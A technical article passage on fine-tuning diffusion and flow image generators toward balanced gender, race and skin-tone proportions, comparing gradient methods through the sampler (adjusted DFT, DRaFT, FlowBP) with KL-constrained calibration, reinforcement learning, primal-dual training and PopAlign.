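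- $B_t$ is a matrix that describes how all the later steps transform the change. Since $t$ counts down during sampling, the later steps are those numbered $t-1$ to 1.

The matrix $\partial \epsilon^{(s)}/\partial z_s$ inside $B_t$ is the Jacobian of step $s$. Each entry is the derivative of one number in the predicted noise with respect to one number in the latent. The noise and the latent each contain 16,384 numbers, so the matrix has about 268 million entries.

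For the third-to-last step, $B_3$ is a product of two brackets. With $J_s$ for the Jacobian of step $s$ multiplied by its coefficient, it expands to

$$B_3 = (I - J_1)(I - J_2) = I - J_1 - J_2 + J_1J_2.$$

Only the $I$ term contains no Jacobians from other steps. The number of terms doubles with each step further back, so with 20 steps the earliest prediction has $2^{19}$ terms, more than half a million. Backpropagation multiplies the brackets without expanding them, but its result still includes all these terms.

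The product can grow quickly. If the latent were a single number and each bracket equaled 1.2, a small change to the starting latent would grow by 20 percent at every step and be $1.2^{20} \approx 38$ times as large after 20 steps. The first noise prediction passes through the 19 steps after it, so its term would have a factor of about 32, while the last prediction's term would have a factor of 1. If the terms were otherwise equal, the first five steps would supply 61 percent of the gradient and the last five 4 percent.

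The growth also depends heavily on the size of the bracket. Over 20 steps, a bracket of 1.15 gives a total growth factor of 16, while a bracket of 1.25 gives 87. Two images whose brackets differ slightly can therefore produce gradients of very different sizes, which makes the average over a small batch noisy.

Shen and colleagues checked whether real U-Nets behave like this. Full Jacobians required too much computation, so they replaced the gradient arriving from the loss and the decoder with random Gaussian numbers and measured the size of each step's term in 20 runs. The size and variance exploded toward $t = 1{,}000$ when $B_t$ was included, but not when it was removed, whether or not $A_t$ remained.

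### Testing the exact gradient

They then tried the exact gradient, which they call naive DFT, on a simple task. They trained a soft prompt to make the model's output resemble a single fixed target image, using the image-preservation loss to measure the distance between them. They compared the exact gradient with a version that removes $B_t$ and one that also weights every step equally, running each three times.

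The exact gradient had not reduced the loss after 1,000 iterations. Both adjusted gradients reduced it, and the one with equal weights trained more stably. The other differs from the exact gradient only in lacking $B_t$, so its success is good evidence that $B_t$ kept the loss from falling.

Exact gradients can work, despite the result of this test. Clark and colleagues sent them through all 50 sampling steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to train LoRA adapters, and substantially raised the scores they were training for. They also found that gradients grew as they passed through more steps, and that training through fewer steps worked better. Clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a set size, only partly made up the difference. It scales the whole gradient by one number, so a few early steps can still dominate it.

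The two groups trained different weights toward different goals. Shen and colleagues also ran their model in 16-bit arithmetic, whose largest number is 65,504, so an exploding gradient can exceed that limit. Either difference might explain why one group made no progress and the other made slow progress.

### The adjusted gradient

Adjusted DFT sets $B_t = I$ and $A_t = 1$ for every step, which leaves a plain sum of the local gradients:

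$$\left(\frac{dz_0}{d\theta}\right)_{\text{adjusted}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial \epsilon^{(t)}}{\partial \theta}$$

The reasoning starts from the sampling equation. Substituting each step into the next gives the final latent as a weighted sum of all the noise predictions, plus the random noise:

$$z_0 = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\,\epsilon_\theta(g_\phi(P), z_t, t) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_T}}\,z_T + \sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{\sigma_t}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_{t-1}}}\,w_t$$

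(The published formula omits $\sigma_t$.) The weights $\theta$ affect this sum directly, through each prediction, and indirectly, through the latents $z_t$ that later predictions receive. Setting $B_t = I$ keeps the direct effect and treats every $z_t$ as a fixed input.

Setting $A_t = 1$ gives every step equal weight. In Stable Diffusion's schedule, $\beta_t$ rises from 0.00085 to 0.012, which makes $A_t$ about 0.18 at $t = 1{,}000$, 0.011 at $t = 500$ and 0.005 at $t = 100$. Without the change, the first prediction would count about 35 times as much as one near the end. Shen and colleagues cite earlier findings that weighting the steps suitably speeds up ordinary diffusion training.

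### The algorithm step by step

The procedure that Shen and colleagues give as pseudocode needs only small changes to a normal sampling loop:

1. Draw the number of time steps at random from 19 to 23, so that the weights don't overfit to one schedule.
2. Compute a coefficient $C_t = 1/A_t$ for each step. Divide all the coefficients by their geometric mean, so that they multiply to 1.
3. Start from random noise $z_T$. At each step, make a detached copy of the current latent, which has the same values but which the software treats as a constant when it computes gradients.
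4. Give the detached copy and the prompt's vectors to the U-Net. Attach a rule to the predicted noise that multiplies its gradient by $C_t$ on the way back.
5. Pass the predicted noise and the original latent, which isn't detached, to the solver to get the next latent.
6. After the last step, decode the image, compute the loss and backpropagate.

Steps 4 and 5 separate two routes by which one latent influences the next. The solver carries part of the old latent directly into the new one, and the gradient can travel back along this route, where it is only multiplied by known numbers. The other route runs through the U-Net, and the gradient can't travel back along it because the latent is detached. Detaching doesn't change any values, so the sampler produces the same images as it would without detaching.

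As a result, every noise prediction receives the same signal apart from a constant. For one of the six men in the earlier example batch whose target is "woman", the gradient at $z_0$ describes how each of the latent's 16,384 numbers should change to raise the classifier's probability of "woman". Apart from the constant, the U-Net's prediction at the first step, when the latent is almost pure noise, receives the same gradient as its prediction at the last step.

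If the developer is training the text encoder, the gradient flows from each noise prediction back through the U-Net to the prompt's vectors. These vectors are the same at every step, so their gradients add up, and a single backward pass through the encoder converts the sum into an update. The U-Net's weights stay frozen, but the gradient still has to pass through it at every step, so training a small component saves less computation than one might expect from its parameter count.

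The formula sets every step weight to 1, while the algorithm sets them all to the geometric mean of the $A_t$. This makes little difference because the optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels any constant factor in the gradient. The equalisation is approximate because $A_t$ comes from the 1,000-step sampling equation, and a solver that covers the same range in about 20 larger steps combines the predictions somewhat differently.

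### What the adjustment discards

The adjusted gradient omits the effect of earlier steps on later predictions. Suppose a weight change makes the first few steps produce a slightly narrower jaw. The later steps then receive a different latent, and the U-Net might add other features that suit the new jaw or restore the old one. The exact gradient accounts for both possible responses, while the adjusted gradient treats the later predictions as unchanged.

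This makes the gradient statistically biased, meaning that averaging over more images wouldn't bring it to the exact value. Shen and colleagues called the method "biased direct finetuning" in the first version of their paper.

A biased gradient still lowers the loss if it points less than 90 degrees away from the exact gradient and the update is small enough. In the toy case, the exact gradient is about 187 times the local gradient and the adjusted gradient is 20 times the local gradient. Both have the same sign, so both move the weights in the right direction, and the optimiser corrects for the difference in size. With thousands of dimensions, the Jacobians also rotate the gradient, so the adjusted gradient isn't guaranteed to be within 90 degrees of the exact one.

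Training also computes the loss on newly generated images at every iteration, so a wrong gradient may lead to a poor update but can't make an unbalanced batch look balanced. More seriously, training could settle at parameters where the adjusted gradient averages zero even though the loss could still fall.

*Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced DRTune, which fine-tunes diffusion models to raise a reward, a score that a separate model gives each image. DRTune detaches the latent before it enters the U-Net, as adjusted DFT does, and computes gradients for only some of the sampling steps. The paper reports that detaching the latent reduced gradient explosion and sped up convergence.

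### Using only some of the steps

Another way to limit the product $B_t$ is to stop the gradient after it has gone back through a few sampling steps. The DAL gives each image a fixed target within an update, so minimising this loss is similar to maximising a reward. A developer could therefore in principle use any method for reward gradients.

Clark and colleagues call the exact method DRaFT and its truncated version DRaFT-$K$, where the gradient passes through only the last $K$ steps. In their tests with a score for aesthetic quality, performance fell as $K$ rose above 10, and $K = 1$, which uses only the final step, was the most compute-efficient. They improved this version with DRaFT-LV (for "low variance"), which adds fresh noise to the finished image, denoises it once more and includes the gradient from this extra copy. With two such copies, training was about twice as efficient for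 around 10 percent more computation.

A gradient from the final step can affect the whole sampling process because the U-Net uses the same weights at every step. Clark and colleagues tested this by turning on their trained LoRA adapters for only part of the sampling. The adapters changed the image well before the final step, and turning them on early also affected the result.

ReFL, an earlier method that Clark and colleagues used for comparison, stops sampling at a random late step, estimates the clean image in one step and scores the estimate. In demographic fine-tuning, the face detector and the classifier would then run on a less finished image. AlignProp, which Prabhudesai and colleagues published in 2023, also sends reward gradients through the sampler, but randomly varies how many of the final steps they pass through.

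Truncation also biases the gradient. According to *Reward Score Matching* (2026), DRaFT-$K$ gives no guidance to steps before the last $K$, whereas full DRaFT is unbiased but needs too much memory to be practical for large models. Adjusted DFT instead keeps a gradient for every step but drops the connections between steps.

The best number of steps to send the gradient through seems to depend on the task. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) fine-tuned a video model and found that its overall score rose from 53.16 with one step to 54.36, 55.05 and 55.38 with two, three and four. The last gain was close to the ordinary variation between runs. Peak memory grew from 56 to 75 gigabytes, about 6 for each extra step.

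Relying on the last steps is risky for group proportions because the shape of the face is mostly settled by then, so the easiest way to raise the probability of "woman" may be to change fine texture. Clark and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned a model so that an image classifier would label its bears, dogs and mice as cats. The animals kept their shapes but acquired cat-like textures. They attributed this to the classifier's heavy reliance on texture, which a gender classifier could share. Including the early steps in the gradient lets training change the structure of the face as well, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

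### Evidence from newer models

Newer image generators often use flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction the latent should move (its velocity) instead of the noise. Sampling still takes repeated steps, so sending the gradient back through them poses the same problem. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares several solutions on three such models: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.2-Klein-base.

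One of their methods, FlowBP-Sparse, closely resembles adjusted DFT. It first runs the full sampler without tracking gradients and stores the latents and velocities. It then reruns a random subset of the steps with gradients switched on, treating the stored latents as constants. The resulting gradient is a weighted sum of local gradients, with no Jacobians from other steps:

$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta} = -\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} h_i\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_i)}{\partial \theta}$$

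Here $x_0$ is the final sample, $\mathcal{A}$ is the chosen subset of steps, $v_\theta$ is the predicted velocity and $h_i$ is the length of step $i$. Unlike adjusted DFT, the method keeps the solver's own weights.

A related method, FlowBP-Bridge, restores a little of the missing information. It splits the sampling path at one step and lets the gradient pass through that step's Jacobian, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. No term contains more than one Jacobian, so the gradient can't grow exponentially.

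| Method | Image that the loss scores | Steps that receive a gradient | Links between steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive DFT, full DRaFT | Finished image | All | All |
| DRaFT-$K$ | Finished image | Last $K$ | Among the last $K$ |
| ReFL | One-jump estimate from a late step | One random late step | None |
| DRTune | One-jump estimate from a late step | A subset | None |
| Adjusted DFT | Finished image | All, with equal weight | None |
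| FlowBP-Sparse | Finished image | A random subset | None |
| FlowBP-Bridge | Finished image | A subset on both sides of the split | One Jacobian |

Wang and colleagues trained with a reward model that predicts which images people prefer. On FLUX.1-dev, the average score rose from 0.302 to 0.408 with FlowBP-Sparse and to 0.412 with FlowBP-Bridge, while ReFL, DRaFT-LV and DRTune scored between 0.390 and 0.393. FlowBP-Sparse scored within 0.004 of FlowBP-Bridge on all three models, so dropping every link between steps made very little difference on this measure.

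The difference was larger in a test of whether objects appeared where the prompt asked. FlowBP-Sparse raised accuracy on FLUX.1-dev from 18 to 22 percent, and FlowBP-Bridge raised it to 27 percent. Layout might depend more on how later steps respond to early ones, but FlowBP-Sparse did better at producing the right number of objects, so the pattern isn't consistent.

These results make the central simplification of adjusted DFT more credible than it was in 2023, when the direct evidence was a test with one target image. However, they are based on preference scores and provide little evidence about group proportions. Shen and colleagues' test compared three gradients, none of them truncated, so it does not show whether adjusted DFT meets a target distribution better than DRaFT-$K$ would.

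Some other recent methods keep the information from later steps without using the exact gradient as the weight update. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) describes two. Adjoint Matching carries the reward gradient backward along the sampling path and uses it to construct a target velocity, which the network learns to predict. VGG-Flow learns a value function whose gradient determines how far the new velocities should depart from the original ones. It also aims to preserve the variety of the original model's images. This would be useful in demographic fine-tuning, because Clark and colleagues found that models trained for long on a single reward produced nearly identical images.

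### What the training costs

Even with the adjusted gradient, each update requires generating a full batch of images and sending gradients back through every sampling step. Besides the 20-step sampler, Shen and colleagues used two measures to fit this into memory:

- Storing the diffusion model's numbers in 16 bits (float16) takes half the memory of the usual 32.
- Gradient checkpointing discards most of the intermediate results of the forward pass and recomputes them when the backward pass needs them. This saves memory but takes extra computation.

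Shen and colleagues' four main runs each took 48 to 56 hours on eight GPUs, or 384 to 448 GPU-hours. The gender run averaged about 17 seconds per iteration. In each iteration, the model being trained generates 24 images and the frozen copy of the original model generates 24 counterparts, for a total of 480,000 images over the run. At 20 steps per image, the trained model's 24 images alone require 480 noise predictions, and guidance doubles the number of U-Net evaluations. Checkpointing then repeats much of this work during the backward pass.

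FlowBP-Sparse suggests a way to shorten the backward pass. Because the adjusted gradient has no links between steps, a developer could compute it for a random subset of the 20 steps in each iteration. The updates would be noisier, and the full sampler would still have to run to produce the finished images. Other methods avoid sending a gradient through the sampler, and LightFair trains the text encoder with less computation.

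## Matching proportions with rewards, constraints and preference data

A developer can fine-tune a model toward a target distribution without differentiating through the classifier or the sampler. The developer only needs to know which group each finished image shows, and a person, a language model or a face classifier can supply that label. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, define the general goal as finding the model closest to the original among all those that meet the target proportions.

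### The smallest change that meets the target

For a target of half women and half men, let $h(x) = 1$ if image $x$ shows a woman and $h(x) = 0$ if it shows a man. The average of $h$ over a model's images is then its share of women, and the target value $h^*$ is 0.5. Smith and colleagues write the problem as

$$p_{\theta^*} = \underset{p_\theta}{\arg\min}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[h(x)] = h^*.$$

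Here $p_{\text{base}}$ is the original model's distribution over images and $p_\theta$ is the fine-tuned model's. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are. It is the average of $\ln\big(p_\theta(x)/p_{\text{base}}(x)\big)$ over images from the fine-tuned model, measured in nats, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

If a network could represent any distribution at all, the solution would have a simple form:

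$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\, e^{\alpha h(x)}$$

The factor $e^{\alpha}$ multiplies the probability of every image that shows a woman, and a final rescaling makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the original model shows 80 percent men and 20 percent women. The odds of a woman are one to four, so equal shares require $e^{\alpha} = 4$. The total is then $0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 = 1.6$, and dividing by it leaves a factor of 2.5 for each image of a woman and 0.625 for each image of a man. The divergence from the original is

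$$0.5\ln 2.5 + 0.5\ln 0.625 \approx 0.22 \text{ nats}.$$

For a prompt with only 5 percent women, the factors would be 10 and 0.53, and the cost would rise to 0.83 nats.

Because every image of a woman has the same factor, their probabilities relative to one another don't change. A woman in a hospital corridor who was three times as likely as a woman at a desk is still three times as likely. In symbols,

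$$p^*(x \mid \text{woman}) = \frac{2.5\,p_{\text{base}}(x)}{0.5} = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{0.2} = p_{\text{base}}(x \mid \text{woman}),$$

and the same holds for men. No other model that meets the target is as close to the original, because the divergence splits into two parts:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}) = \sum_g p(g)\ln\frac{p(g)}{p_{\text{base}}(g)} + \sum_g p(g)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid g)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid g)\big)$$

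The sum over group shares is 0.22 nats for every model with equal shares. The sum over differences within groups is zero if fine-tuning changes only the proportions, meaning that the images of women and the images of men are each distributed as before, and positive otherwise.

Even this ideal can change how often non-demographic features appear across the whole set of images. Suppose 30 percent of the women and 60 percent of the men in the original images wear white coats. If reweighting raises the share of women from 20 to 50 percent, the share of images with white coats falls from 54 to 45 percent.

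Shen and colleagues' image-preservation loss points toward a different ideal, because it favours turning some of the men into women and leaving their surroundings alone. If the model converted men without regard to their clothing, the results would differ as follows:

| | Women | White coats among women | White coats among men | White coats overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20% | 30% | 60% | 54% |
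| Reweighting images | 50% | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| Converting men into women | 50% | 48% | 60% | 54% |

The result of steering a trained diffusion model toward a reward depends on how one measures distance from the original model. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) compares several such measures. With KL divergence, the best distribution reweights the original images. With Wasserstein distance, which measures how far individual samples have to move, the solution replaces each sample with a nearby one that has a higher reward. Reweighting preserves any stereotype in how the original model depicts women, while replacing samples dilutes it.

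### Two losses that approximate the ideal

Nobody can solve the constrained problem exactly for a large image model, since the share of women and the KL divergence are both averages over every image the model could produce. Smith and colleagues propose two losses that approximate the problem using batches of generated images.

The relax loss replaces the strict constraint with a penalty for missing the target:

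$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{relax}}(\theta) = \big\|\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[h(x)] - h^*\big\|^2 + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}\big)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between meeting the target and staying close to the original model. In the example with 20 percent women, the loss is lowest at 28 percent women if $\lambda = 1$, at 44 percent if $\lambda = 0.1$ and at 49 percent if $\lambda = 0.01$. Because of this trade-off, the model always stops short of the target.

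Estimating the penalty from a batch takes some care. A model that meets its target exactly still produces uneven batches, so the squared gap measured on a batch is too large on average. Smith and colleagues subtract the expected excess. For $M$ images with batch average $\bar{h}$, their estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathcal{L}}^{\text{viol}} = \big\|\bar{h} - h^*\big\|^2 - \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\|h(x_m) - \bar{h}\big\|^2.$$

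Without this correction, training would push the model toward the wrong proportion whenever the target shares are unequal. A group's share varies less from batch to batch when the group is rare, so a model could lower the uncorrected penalty by making the smaller group rarer. For a target of 25 percent old people and batches of four, the uncorrected penalty is lowest at 17 percent. With batches of 24, the gap from the target shrinks to about one percentage point.

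The reward loss instead gives each image a fixed reward, $\alpha h(x)$, and subtracts the average reward from the KL divergence:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{reward}}(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}\big) - \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\alpha h(x)] + \text{constant}$$

A score for single images can't express a proportion on its own, but adding the KL term makes this possible. In the running example, with $p$ as the share of women, the loss becomes

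$$p\ln\frac{p}{0.2} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.8} - \alpha p,$$

which curves upward and has its minimum at $p = 0.5$ when $\alpha = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

The right reward depends on how skewed the original model is for the prompt. If 5 percent of the original model's images for a prompt showed women and a developer used $\alpha = \ln 4$, the loss would be lowest at only 17 percent women. Smith and colleagues therefore generate $N$ images from the original model and choose the $\alpha$ that would balance that sample. No finite reward can balance a sample that contains no women.

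### Learning from labels instead of pixel gradients

To reduce either loss, training has to work out how the weights affect the share of women. Smith and colleagues use the score-function gradient, which for a score $f$ that doesn't itself depend on the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\big[f(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

"Score" here is the statistical term for the gradient of a log-probability, not a bias score. The formula contains no derivative of $f$. Training generates a batch of images, labels each one, and changes the weights to make images with a high $f$ more probable and those with a low $f$ less probable.

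In a diffusion model, $x$ stands for the whole sequence of latents. If the sampler adds fresh noise at every step, each latent has a Gaussian distribution given the one before, and the log-probability of the sequence is a sum over steps. Its gradient is a sum of local gradients with every latent held fixed, so it contains no product of Jacobians that could explode. Adjusted DFT discards terms to get the same structure. The score-function gradient needs no such approximation and is correct on average.

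The drawback is noise, because a label provides only one piece of information per image, whereas a gradient through the classifier contains a direction of change for every pixel. In a batch with 20 men and 4 women, the relax loss makes the sampling paths that led to the women more probable and those that led to the men less probable. It provides no information about how any image of a man would have to change, and a batch without women contains no example to reinforce. Smith and colleagues reduce the noise by comparing each image's score with the average of the others in the batch.

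### How well calibration works

Smith and colleagues first tested the method on a diffusion model that generates single numbers from two separate clusters. Both losses accurately raised one cluster's share from 50 to 80 percent. In harder tests, they tried to halve the share of a rare cluster, using batches of 100. The error fell by 80 to 90 percent when the cluster made up 1 percent of the samples, and by about half when it made up 0.1 percent. Surprisingly, training worked even at 0.1 percent, although nine batches in ten contained no member of the cluster. Raising a cluster from 0.1 percent to a fixed share of 80 percent worked well, perhaps because the cluster stops being rare as training proceeds.

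Both losses could handle a few simultaneous constraints. With 1,000 constraints, the relax loss still removed most of the error, though it moved the model further from the original than necessary. The reward loss usually failed with more than 30, because no set of rewards could balance the initial sample on every constraint at once. Equal shares across eight combinations of gender and race require only seven independent constraints for one prompt, but a thousand occupations would require 7,000.

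For their image experiment, Smith and colleagues used TarFlow, a model with 463 million parameters that had been trained to generate animal faces, not people. TarFlow is not a diffusion model. It turns noise into an image through an invertible function, so it can compute the exact probability of any image. Its wildlife category had six species, but about 36 percent of the wildlife images it generated showed lions, and fewer than 7 percent showed foxes or wolves. The constraint required equal shares of all six species, as labeled by a language model that can read images.

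After training with the relax loss and $\lambda = 0.0001$, the total variation distance from equal shares fell from 0.306 to 0.101. This distance is the fraction of images that would have to switch species to make the shares equal. The reward loss barely changed the proportions. Smith and colleagues compared the two fine-tuned models only with the original, leaving out Shen and colleagues' method because it requires an existing classifier that returns probabilities.

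The calibrated images were also somewhat worse. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the features of generated and real images are more alike, rose from 15.9 to 21.0. About 8 percent of the images showed animals outside the wildlife category, and some blended several species. The ideal solution would not have made either problem more common within a species, so the trained network was further from the ideal than its remaining error in the proportions suggests.

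The test closest to demographic fine-tuning used a language model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. Before fine-tuning, it wrote about a woman in only 18 percent of children's stories that began with a lawyer. Smith and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter on the combined losses for many professions, and the relax loss reduced the gender imbalance by up to 94 percent. Of six professions left out of training, four became significantly more balanced and two became less balanced. The researchers recommend trying the reward loss first because it requires no search over $\lambda$, but the relax loss corrected the proportions more reliably across their tests.

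### One reward for a whole batch

*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) had already applied score-function gradients to images of people, using Stable Diffusion 2. It treated each sampling step as an action and gave a reward only after the last step. The training prompts were captions that a model wrote for 240 million pictures of people on Pinterest, excluding captions that mentioned race or ethnicity.

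In each iteration they took 128 prompts and generated 16 images for each. A classifier sorted the images into four skin-tone categories, and the 16 images for a prompt received a joint reward:

$$r = -\sqrt{\sum_{a=1}^{4}\left(\hat{p}_a - \tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2}$$

Here $\hat{p}_a$ is the share of images in category $a$. Four images in each category give the best possible reward, 0, and all 16 images in one category give the worst, −0.87.

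All 16 images in a batch share the same reward, so it doesn't distinguish the images that bring the batch closer to the target proportions from those that don't. If 13 images show people with the lightest skin and the other three categories appear once each, every image gets a reward of −0.65, including the three with skin tones that should become more common. Training can make progress only by comparing batches. A batch with 12 light-skinned people and 2 in one of the other categories gets −0.58, so over many batches the rarer skin tones occur more often in images with above-average rewards. The relax loss provides more information from the same labels because its gradient differs between groups within a single batch.

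Zhang and colleagues measured the result using the same formula but dropped the minus sign, so lower scores are better. Their comparison included RAFT, which repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own highest-reward images, and a method that weights the training loss by reward.

| Model | 100 occupations | 200 descriptions of people with objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.556 | 0.576 |
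| Reward-weighted training | 0.562 | 0.527 |
| RAFT | 0.464 | 0.527 |
| Batch reward | 0.453 | 0.498 |

The improvement leaves most of the skew in place. The most common skin tone appears in 73 percent of images at 0.556 and 64 percent at 0.453, if the other three categories split the rest equally. On occupations, the much simpler RAFT did nearly as well.

On a combined set of test prompts, training only for skin-tone diversity lowered a model's score on ImageReward, a network that predicts human preferences, from 0.273 to 0.093. Training only for ImageReward raised the skin-tone imbalance from 0.567 to 0.659, so a developer who balances a model and then tunes it for attractive images could undo some of the balancing. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model jointly for skin-tone diversity, human preference and correct combinations of objects, the imbalance fell to 0.499 and the ImageReward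 score rose to 0.701.

They suspect that methods with access to a reward model's gradient exploit its flaws more easily. In their tests with ImageReward, models trained through that gradient often produced images crowded with fine detail and noise, and human raters preferred the images from reinforcement learning. None of the gradient-based methods in their comparison trained for skin tone, so it is untested whether a skin-tone or gender classifier would show the same pattern. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute. All the experiments ran on 128 A100 GPUs, and its preference run took 12.1 hours, compared with 8.4 for DRaFT.

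### Constraints with weights that adjust themselves

The relax loss stops short of its target because $\lambda$ is fixed, and the reward loss depends on a good initial estimate of $\alpha$. A primal-dual method avoids both problems by adjusting the weight of each constraint during training. Khalafi, Ding and Ribeiro (2024), in *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training*, developed one for diffusion models that learn from a dataset. The constraints require the model to stay close to additional distributions, such as the images of an under-represented group:

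$$\underset{p}{\text{minimise}}\; D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\text{KL}}(q^i \,\|\, p) \le b_i$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of the full dataset, $q^i$ is that of group $i$, and $b_i$ is the largest divergence the developer will accept. Each constraint has a multiplier $\lambda_i$, which starts at zero. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. Train the model with the usual denoising loss on the full dataset plus $\lambda_i$ times the denoising loss on group $i$.
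2. Increase $\lambda_i$ if the loss on group $i$ is still above its limit, and reduce it, but never below zero, if the loss is under the limit.

Khalafi and colleagues proved that the ideal solution is a mixture of the datasets in which the full dataset has weight 1 and each group has weight $\lambda_i$. If women make up 20 percent of the images, a weight of 0.6 on the women's images raises their share to $(0.2 + 0.6)/1.6 = 50$ percent. The images within each group keep their original distribution, so the result is the same as reweighting the women's images by 2.5 and the rest by 0.625.

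Setting the limit is less convenient than specifying a proportion. In the ideal case, a limit of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats corresponds to a share of one half, but the algorithm applies the limit to the denoising loss, which also depends on how varied the group's images are. With equal limits, the model therefore generates a more varied group more often.

On CelebA, where 42 percent of the faces are labeled "male", the constrained model generated men more often than an ordinary one, and FID fell from 19.6 to 11.6. Some of that improvement may come from the new proportions, because FID depends on them as well as on image quality. Khalafi and colleagues also fine-tuned a model of handwritten digits on the one digit missing from its original training data. It quickly overfitted to the new digit without a constraint, but generated all ten digits when constrained to stay close to the original model.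 They left text-to-image models to future work.

Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues (2025), in *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning*, extended the approach to rewards. The fine-tuned model must reach a minimum average for each reward while staying as close as possible to the original in KL divergence. If the reward is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, with a minimum of 0.5, the multiplier update is

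$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(0.5 - \text{share of women})\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. As long as women make up less than half of the images, their reward keeps growing. In the example with 20 percent women, it would settle at $\ln 4$, the value that the reward loss has to estimate in advance. Smith and colleagues call this method closely related to their relax loss and note that its tests involved at most four constraints. The cost of the adjustment is that the model must be retrained, at least approximately, whenever the multipliers change.

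### Preferring one set of images to another

A developer can also collect all the images before training begins. *PopAlign* (Li, Singh and Grover, 2024) adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs. DPO makes the preferred output more probable and the rejected output less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the original model. For the prompt "doctor", an image of a man is no better or worse than an image of a woman, so *PopAlign* applies the preference to sets of images rather than single images.

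Sampling a balanced set directly from the original model is impractical. Among 100 images from SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5, Li and colleagues found only 6 female doctors, and not one female engineer. They therefore built the sets as follows:

1. They asked ChatGPT for 300 prompts that imply no gender or race, such as one for a botanist cataloguing plants.
2. They generated 100 images from each neutral prompt, which became the losing set.
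3. They added words for two genders and six racial groups to the prompts and generated 10 images from each version. These became the winning set.
4. They used a face detector and a classifier to discard unclear or incorrect images, such as astronauts in helmets.
5. They trained on both sets with the neutral prompt as the caption.

The probability of a set of independent images is the product of their separate probabilities. This allowed Li and colleagues to replace the comparison of whole sets with a bound that handles one image and one sampling step at a time:

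$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\gamma\,\beta\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(z_{t-1} \mid z_t, P)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z_{t-1} \mid z_t, P)} - \mu\right)\right)\right]$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen original model, $\gamma$ is $+1$ for a winning image and $-1$ for a losing one, $\beta$ limits how far the fine-tuned model moves from the original, and $\mu$ is the average log-ratio in the batch. Training needs neither a classifier nor a full sampling run. It took 750 iterations on four A5000 GPUs with two images per GPU, far less compute than the 384 GPU-hours of Shen and colleagues' gender run.

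This loss doesn't measure the proportions the model produces, so the final proportions depend on the composition of the sets and the value of $\beta$. Consider a simplified version that treats each image as a whole, with women making up half of the winning set and 20 percent of the losing set. At the optimum, the odds of generating a woman are the original odds multiplied by $4^{1/\beta}$. A model that starts at 20 percent women reaches equal shares with $\beta = 1$ but only 33 percent women with $\beta = 2$. Li and colleagues used $\beta = 5{,}000$, but their value is on a different scale because it applies to single sampling steps. In their experiments, a higher $\beta$ preserved image quality but left more imbalance.

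They tested 100 new prompts with 100 images each, and also fine-tuned SDXL on only the winning sets. The discrepancies below measure distance from equal shares.

| Model | Gender discrepancy | Race discrepancy | Fit to neutral prompts (CLIP score) | Correct identity when requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SDXL | 0.417 | 0.666 | 28.2 | 99.8% |
| Trained on winning sets only | 0.307 | 0.471 | 21.3 | 95.1% |
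| PopAlign | 0.184 | 0.258 | 28.2 | 98.0% |

For a single prompt, a gender discrepancy of 0.417 corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21, and 0.184 to about 63 to 37. Human judges who saw sets of five images also rated PopAlign as fairer and similar in quality.

The losing images seem to help the model keep content that the training data leaves out. Li and colleagues illustrated this with a one-dimensional model of three clusters, where two stood for men and women and the third for unrelated content such as trees. The preference data contained no trees. PopAlign and training on the winning set alone both balanced men and women, but only PopAlign kept the trees.

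PopAlign still changes more than the proportions. Its winning images come from prompts such as "female engineer", and the women SDXL generates for that prompt may differ in clothing, age or setting from the few it generates for "engineer". Training makes the images for the neutral prompt more like those for the explicit one. Li and colleagues avoided prompts for which equal shares would be factually wrong, such as US presidents in the 1800s.

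### Ordinary training on balanced synthetic images

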